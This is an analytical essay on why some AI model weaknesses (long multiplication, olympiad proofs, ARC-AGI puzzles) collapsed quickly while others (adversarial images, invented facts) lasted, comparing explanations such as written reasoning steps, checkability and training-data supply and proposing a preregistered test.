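Some weaknesses collapsed without help from added software. The leading models multiplied 20-digit numbers without tools in October 2026, and OpenAI said that its 2025 IMO model had no tools. Letting models look things up has reduced invented facts since at least 2020, yet the problem persisted. Software therefore explains why some errors disappear for users of a particular product, but it does little to explain which weaknesses collapse in the models themselves.

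### The supply of practice problems

A program can generate arithmetic problems and their answers almost without limit. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, while the IMO adds six problems a year. If the supply of problems determined how easily developers could fix a weakness, arithmetic should have been far easier to fix than olympiad mathematics.

Developers found several ways to get more mathematics problems. Hubert and colleagues had far fewer problems written in Lean than in ordinary language, so they translated ordinary-language problems into 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof. Many of these were different versions of the same problem, and some were mistranslated, so the collection was less varied than its size suggests. Practicing on variants of the hardest problems raised the share of past IMO problems that AlphaProof solved by 15 percentage points compared with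 a long search, but took up to hundreds of processor-days per problem.

Geometry problems are easier to generate from scratch. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaGeometry 2 trained on at least ten times as much generated data as its predecessor. It solved 83% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor. Its proof-search software was also about 100 times faster, so the extra data explain only part of the gain.

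*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, a system that began with about 7,000 formal problems and solutions, few of them at expert level. During training, a program added points and lines to random figures, and a geometry prover picked out the valid constructions and the statements to prove. This produced 6,000 more problems, with difficulty measured by the number of steps in the proof.

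New problems are useful only if they differ enough from the old ones. *Question Begets Question* (2026), which describes generating problems from AIME questions to train an Alibaba model, says generated problems have had limited benefit partly because they lack variety. Its method produced more varied problems. After each round, it built new problems only from those the model had solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts, which kept the training from being too hard or too easy.

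Learning to write proofs did not require a large supply of problems. Shao and colleagues trained a model to gold-medal level with 17,503 problems collected from Art of Problem Solving, a website about contest mathematics. A small collection can provide a lot of practice because a model can write many proofs for each problem and learn from the marks for all of them.

A large supply of training examples wasn't sufficient either. Programs can produce altered versions of any picture, but image classifiers trained on them remained vulnerable to such alterations. Standard training on 80,800 multiplication examples didn't teach Bai and colleagues' small transformer to multiply. Generated problems probably sped up progress in formal proofs and geometry, but the supply of examples doesn't distinguish the weaknesses that collapsed from those that lasted.

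### An opponent who searches for failures

The correct product of two numbers stays the same when a model gets better at multiplying, but an attack on an image classifier adapts to the classifier. The attacking program searches for changes to an image that fool that particular classifier, and it searches again after developers retrain the classifier.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a reason why such searches so often succeed. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 color values, so it can vary in 3,072 independent directions. The researchers repeatedly started with random noise and adjusted it until a classifier was more than 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. They found that the resulting pictures varied in about 3,060 directions for an ordinary classifier, compared with about 20 or fewer for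 real photographs of one kind of object.

The classifier therefore labels as cats a huge number of pictures that no person would call a cat. In a simplified mathematical model, the average squared distance from a random picture to such a region is about 500 if the region has few dimensions, but only about 50 if it has all 3,072. A picture of a dog is therefore likely to be close to one that the classifier would label a cat, and an attacker only needs to find that picture.

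Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better. That supports the explanation but doesn't prove that lower dimension causes the resistance, because the training that makes a network robust could also lower the dimension of these regions. Even the most robust networks had regions with far more dimensions than real photographs do.

An opponent can't be the whole explanation, since invented facts and failures at answer-only multiplication persisted without one. The weakness on ARC-AGI-2 also collapsed quickly even though ARC-AGI's designers look for puzzles that current models fail. How often the opponent can respond may matter. ARC-AGI's designers take months or years to replace a set of puzzles, which gives developers time to work on it, while an attacking program can search again as soon as developers change the classifier.

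### Publicity and revenue

Publicity clearly influenced which problems companies worked on. Google DeepMind called the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) a widely recognized "grand challenge" for machine learning when it announced its silver-medal result. An interviewer from the investment firm Sequoia Capital recalled that Sam Altman had included an IMO gold medal in a 2021 pitch to investors.

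But OpenAI's researchers explain their choice of mathematics mainly in terms of measurement. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, from The Transcript Desk, reproduces a 2026 interview in which Jakub Pachocki called mathematics a "North Star" for improving reasoning models, because it is easy to tell whether a model has solved a problem and problems can be as hard as one likes. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* reports similar reasons from Sebastian Bubeck, who added that proofs demand long reasoning without a single error. OpenAI hopes this ability will carry over to sciences such as biology.

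It is hard to tell from these statements how much publicity mattered and how much it mattered that results were easy to check, because a clear score both helps developers train a model and makes a good headline. Companies may also prefer to give scientific reasons in public, even if prestige played a part.

Revenue seems to have mattered less for mathematics. Pachocki said that most of OpenAI's research had become increasingly separate from its short-term product plans. Now that models can do economically valuable work, the company is focusing more on how useful its next models will be. If other companies do the same, commercial value may predict future targets better than it predicted past ones.

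Publicity doesn't necessarily bring a large effort. OpenAI's small IMO team spent about two months on its final push, though it relied on the company's existing models and training systems. Noam Brown said that, about two months before the contest, a colleague had been willing to accept two-to-one odds against a gold medal.

Publicity and revenue help explain when developers start working on a weakness, but they explain much less about how well the work goes. Invented facts are the clearest example, because they did not decline quickly even though developers had good reason to reduce them. Brown said that professors who used reasoning models often complained about convincing but wrong answers to questions the models couldn't solve. Long multiplication, by contrast, improved enormously without much publicity, probably as a by-product of training on mathematics.

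### Comparing the cases

The table compares the main cases on all of these features and on ease of checking. "Easy to check" means easy to check before developers built special checkers. "Small steps" means the test allows the model to write out useful steps. "Software" is marked "yes" if an ordinary program could do the task, even if the test doesn't allow tools.

| Weakness | Result | Easy to check | Small steps | Unlimited practice | Software | No opponent | Publicity or revenue |
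|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication, reasoning condition | collapsed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | little |
| Letter counting, reasoning condition | collapsed (doubtful case) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AIME problems | collapsed | yes | yes | no | partly | yes | yes |
| Olympiad proofs | collapsed | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | collapsed | yes | yes | partly | no | partly | yes |
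| Multiplication, answer-only condition | lasted | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | little |
| Altered images | lasted | yes | no | yes | no | no | little |
| Invented facts | lasted, at least until 2025 | partly | no | partly | partly | yes | yes |
| Analog clocks | neglected, then improved | yes | no | yes | no | yes | little until 2025 |
| Long rows of identical letters | neglected | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | little |

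Whether a task can be done in small written steps best separates the weaknesses that collapsed from those that lasted. Of the eight weaknesses that developers or researchers apparently worked on for years, the five that collapsed all have a "yes" in the column for small written steps, and the three that lasted all have a "no". Ease of checking predicts the wrong outcome for proofs, altered images and answer-only multiplication. An unlimited supply of problems predicts the wrong outcome for those three and for the AIME.

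Small steps alone do not explain the two neglected weaknesses. A model can number a long row of letters step by step, but there is no sign that any developer has trained one to do so. If progress required both small steps and the prospect of publicity or revenue, that would explain why this weakness remains. It would not explain why long multiplication improved without much of either incentive.

Other results don't fit the pattern. Thinking mode barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol count identical letters, so the "yes" for small steps may be too generous. ClockBench scores rose quickly, although written reasoning didn't seem to help. A very large Qwen model got most four-digit products right in the answer-only condition, so a weakness can shrink considerably without written steps, though more slowly.

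### Why the pattern may be misleading

A perfect match in eight cases is weaker evidence than it looks. If coin tosses decided the entries, a given column would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight results, and the chance that at least one of the six columns would match is about 2%. But two of the cases are the same task with and without written steps, so their entries in the matching column differ by definition. Excluding them leaves six cases and raises the chance that at least one column would match to about 9% (1 − (63/64)⁶).

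Even that figure is valid only if the entries don't depend on the results, but anyone who fills in such a table already knows which weaknesses collapsed. Olympiad proofs got a "yes" for small steps, but someone who had seen only the failures of March 2025 might have written "no", reasoning that proofs need insight. The cases are also famous, and people tend to remember a weakness because it vanished suddenly or proved hard to fix.

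Many of the features occur together. Letter counting has all six, so its improvement can't show which of them mattered. It is also unclear whether, or how much, companies targeted letter counting or long multiplication. The experiments that change one condition and keep the task the same are therefore better evidence than the table for the effect of written steps. They show that written steps help a model do a task, but not that they determine how quickly developers can fix a weakness.

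Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, used a more systematic method. They drew up hypotheses, collected 60 tests of language models and recorded 14 properties of each. They then measured how far each test was saturated, meaning that it could no longer tell the best models apart. If s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the statistical uncertainty in the difference between them, the measure is

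S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

A gap half as large as its uncertainty gives S ≈ 0.78, which counts as high saturation. A gap twice as large as its uncertainty gives S ≈ 0.02.

Nearly half the tests were saturated, and older tests were more likely to be. A closed answer format, such as multiple choice, made little difference, although such answers are the easiest to check. This is weak evidence against checkability as the main explanation, because many open questions, such as programming tasks, also have answers that a program can check, and the open and closed tests differed in age. Five models can also have nearly equal scores because they all fail, and a test's age doesn't show when developers began to target it.

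### A prediction that could fail

A fair test would compare the explanations on tasks chosen and rated before anyone knew the results. Researchers could choose 40 tasks that current models usually fail but sometimes get right. Half would be easy to check but hard to split into written steps, such as reading unusual dials. The other half could be split into steps but would be hard to check, such as finding every contradiction in a long contract. People not involved in the training would rate each task on all six features and publish their ratings.

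Developers would then spend equal money and computing power on each task for two years. The researchers would leave a similar group of tasks untargeted to measure how much general progress alone improves results. At the end, they would test the models on new questions in the answer-only, reasoning and tool conditions.

More weaknesses should collapse in the half that splits into steps if written steps matter most, and in the other half if checkability does. If 14 of 20 collapsed in one half and 6 of 20 in the other, the difference of 8 would be fairly strong evidence for the explanation that predicted it, since chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 3. Similar numbers in both halves would count against both explanations.

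Companies are unlikely to run such an experiment, but clock reading offers a small version of it, because the answers are easy to check and written reasoning has not helped so far. ClockBench appeared in September 2025. If a model reads more than 90% of its clocks without tools by September 2027, and the developer confirms having trained the model on clocks, that would be a quick collapse without help from written reasoning, the feature that best separates the other cases. A lower score would mean little unless a developer had seriously tried to improve clock reading.
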